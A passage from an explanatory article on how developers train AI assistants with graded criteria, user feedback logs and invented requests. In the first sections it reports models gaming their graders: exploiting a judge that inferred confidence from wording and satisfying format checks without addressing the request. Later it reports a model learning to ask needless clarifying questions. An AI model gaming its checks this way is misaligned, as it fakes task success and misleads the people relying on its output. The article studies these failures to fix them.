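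The developers had first tried five levels, with different scores for confident and hedged answers. The judge inferred confidence from the wording, and the model learned to exploit that. The simpler rule worked better. Of the questions the model declined at low reasoning effort, it answered 41% wrong at high effort before training with this rule and 12% afterwards.

### Writing criteria instead of answers

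A criterion can be used to grade any number of attempts, including those of later models, whereas a demonstration contains only one answer. For some of Beam's instruction-following tasks, outside suppliers provided requests with an average of about 22 criteria each, and the model got a reward only if its answer met every one. Beam's developers found that this produced more answers that were fully successful than averaging scores across the criteria or giving partial credit, perhaps because a model given partial credit can score fairly well while always failing the same difficult criterion.

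Requiring an answer to meet every criterion is very strict, though. If a model meets each of 22 criteria 97% of the time, independently of the others, its answers pass only 51% of the time. At 90% per criterion, they pass 10% of the time. When every attempt at a task fails, the model can't learn which came closest, so developers need tasks that it sometimes passes.

Models can also satisfy criteria without doing what the user wanted. When Beam's developers trained a model using only automatic checks for things like length and format, it found ways around the underlying request. They added a judge to confirm that each answer addressed it. For professional documents, they went further:

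- They showed some models the criteria and had them look for ways to earn credit without doing the work.
- They had one judge check a document against the criteria and another check whether it achieved its purpose. When the two disagreed, the criteria probably needed fixing.

All of this makes good criteria more expensive than a quick list from an expert. People also have to keep checking the results. Beam's developers regularly collect new human ratings because the model can learn to score well with an automatic judge in ways people dislike, and what people care about changes over time.

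### Learning from the next message

Users often correct an assistant without being paid to. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o classify users' messages in WildChat. It labeled 26.5% as new attempts at an earlier request with feedback, such as a clarification or complaint, and only 1.25% as expressing praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83% were attempts with feedback.

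The team, mostly from Meta, gave a small Llama model the feedback and had it rewrite the unsatisfactory answer. They discarded rewrites that a scoring model didn't rate higher than the original, and trained the Llama model to prefer the remaining ones. They then used OpenAI's o3 to compare the trained model's answers with ChatGPT's original answers on conversations kept out of training.

| Model | Preferred to ChatGPT's original answer |
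|---|---|
| Before training | 32.5% |
| Trained on rewrites made without the feedback | 46.3% |
| Trained on rewrites made with the feedback | 52.0% |

Most of the improvement therefore came from rewriting and selecting answers, which didn't require the user's feedback. The feedback added about six points. Ten people compared answers and preferred a model trained with feedback to the starting model 72.6% of the time, but they didn't compare it with the model trained without feedback.

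A version of the method that also used a summary of each user's preferences improved results on this kind of test by about 23 points with filtering, but by only 2.5 without it. The scoring model's preferences may thus matter at least as much as the users'. Variety also helped, as training on data from 1,268 users worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten users.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, skip the rewriting. Their method compares how likely the model was to write each token $y_i$ of its answer before and after reading the user's next message, $o$:

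$$A_i = \log\frac{p_\theta(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before that token. If $A_i$ is negative, training makes the token less likely.

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants a YES or NO answer. The model writes a full sentence, and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the token after "YES" had a probability of 60% before the complaint and 3% after it. Then $A_i = \log(0.03/0.6) \approx -3$, which strongly discourages the model from continuing past "YES". If the user's next message is about something else, the probabilities barely change and the model learns almost nothing from it.

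Training on about 14,000 conversations chosen for their feedback raised Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score from 49.3 to 51.9, while a random sample of WildChat raised it to 50.7. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved from 37.9 to 46.1 but got slightly worse at hard maths and coding requests. These gains are mostly modest, but copying the logged answers instead cut Qwen3-4B's score from 37.9 to 18.9. Some of those answers came from GPT-3.5, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations, so a log's answers may be poor training material even when its requests are good.

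Users may send a follow-up message even when the answer was good. When a user asked for an email draft in a more formal tone, the method penalised words such as "Hey" and "Quick" in the first version. That version may have been sensible if the user hadn't mentioned formality before. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that users could gradually steer a model towards misleading or unsafe answers, and that their method can't separate such pressure from useful feedback.

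### Consent and missing users

Tülu 3's developers excluded ShareGPT because its users had shared their conversations without agreeing to have them used in training. They also avoided other datasets that contained ShareGPT requests. WildChat's users agreed through a two-step process, but Feuer and Hegde warn that personal information may remain in the log despite its filters. A user also can't consent for a colleague whose email they paste into a chat. Jin and colleagues built summaries of individual users' habits from long histories, and such summaries are even more sensitive.

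A developer can reduce these risks by using less of the log. Reweighting requires only the proportion of each kind of request, so the developer can count the requests of each kind and then delete the text. Another option is to have labellers write new requests from vague descriptions of users' needs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. This protects people better and keeps the general mix of needs, but it doesn't preserve how users word their requests or which details they leave out.

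Even if every user consents to the use of their conversations, the data will leave out people who never used the assistant. Learning from follow-up messages also leaves out users who left after one answer. In the dataset Kleine Buening and colleagues used, around 6,000 of about 20,000 conversations had no second message from the user. Presumably some of those users were satisfied and others had given up.

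Training choices can make such gaps permanent. Beam's developers removed answers containing text in other languages because they intended the model mainly for English. That makes sense for the product, but a later log from Beam will probably contain few requests in other languages, even if many people would like to make them.

To find needs that the log doesn't show, a developer has to go to people whose requests aren't in it, as Kelley did with his interviews and the VizWiz project did by collecting blind people's questions. Even the requests to Facebook M might have helped, because they showed what people would ask a more capable assistant to do.

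### When to invent requests

Developers need to create examples of some important requests because real users rarely make them. A request for help making a weapon may appear only a few times in a million conversations, but the assistant should respond properly the first time. When Tülu 3's developers removed their safety data, much of it machine-written, the model's safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other scores barely changed. They also found that training on harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones helped keep the model from refusing too often.

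Invented requests can also target a specific skill. Tülu 3's developers had GPT-4o write requests involving maths, coding and precise instructions from the point of view of many made-up people. Without these requests, the model's score on a test of following precise instructions fell from 72.8 to 53.6. The drop somewhat overstates their value to users, because the developers had based the instructions on the same types of constraint as the test.

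A product that doesn't exist yet has no logs to use as training data. To teach OLMo 3 to use software tools, its developers had language models write 200,000 complete interactions, including the user's requests and the tools' responses, because simulation was the only practical way to cover a large number of tools. They also recorded about 29,000 interactions with real tools, which were more complex but harder to collect in large numbers.

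Before an assistant is released, it is probably better to have prospective users bring their own tasks to a person playing the assistant than to ask a labeller to imagine both sides. The person playing the assistant should have only the tools the product will have. Once an early version is good enough to release, real requests can gradually replace the invented ones, as they did for InstructGPT.

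Invented situations can teach habits that spread to other tasks. Some of Beam's simulated users withheld details so that the model would learn to ask for them. The model then began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations, and the developers had to add penalties to stop it. Testing on real conversations is the best way to catch such side effects.

People playing the assistant are still useful for introducing behaviour that the model never produces, since reinforcement learning can't reward it. Beam's developers describe how training spreads a behaviour with an equation in which $\pi$ is the share of the model's attempts that show a behaviour and $L$ is the log of its odds, $\pi/(1-\pi)$:

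$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

Here $g$ is how much better those attempts score than the others, and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant for the training process. A related equation for total reward predicted the gains in 318 training runs fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79. If $\pi$ is zero, the behaviour never spreads. If handwritten demonstrations raise $\pi$ from 1% to 10%, the behaviour spreads about nine times as fast at first.
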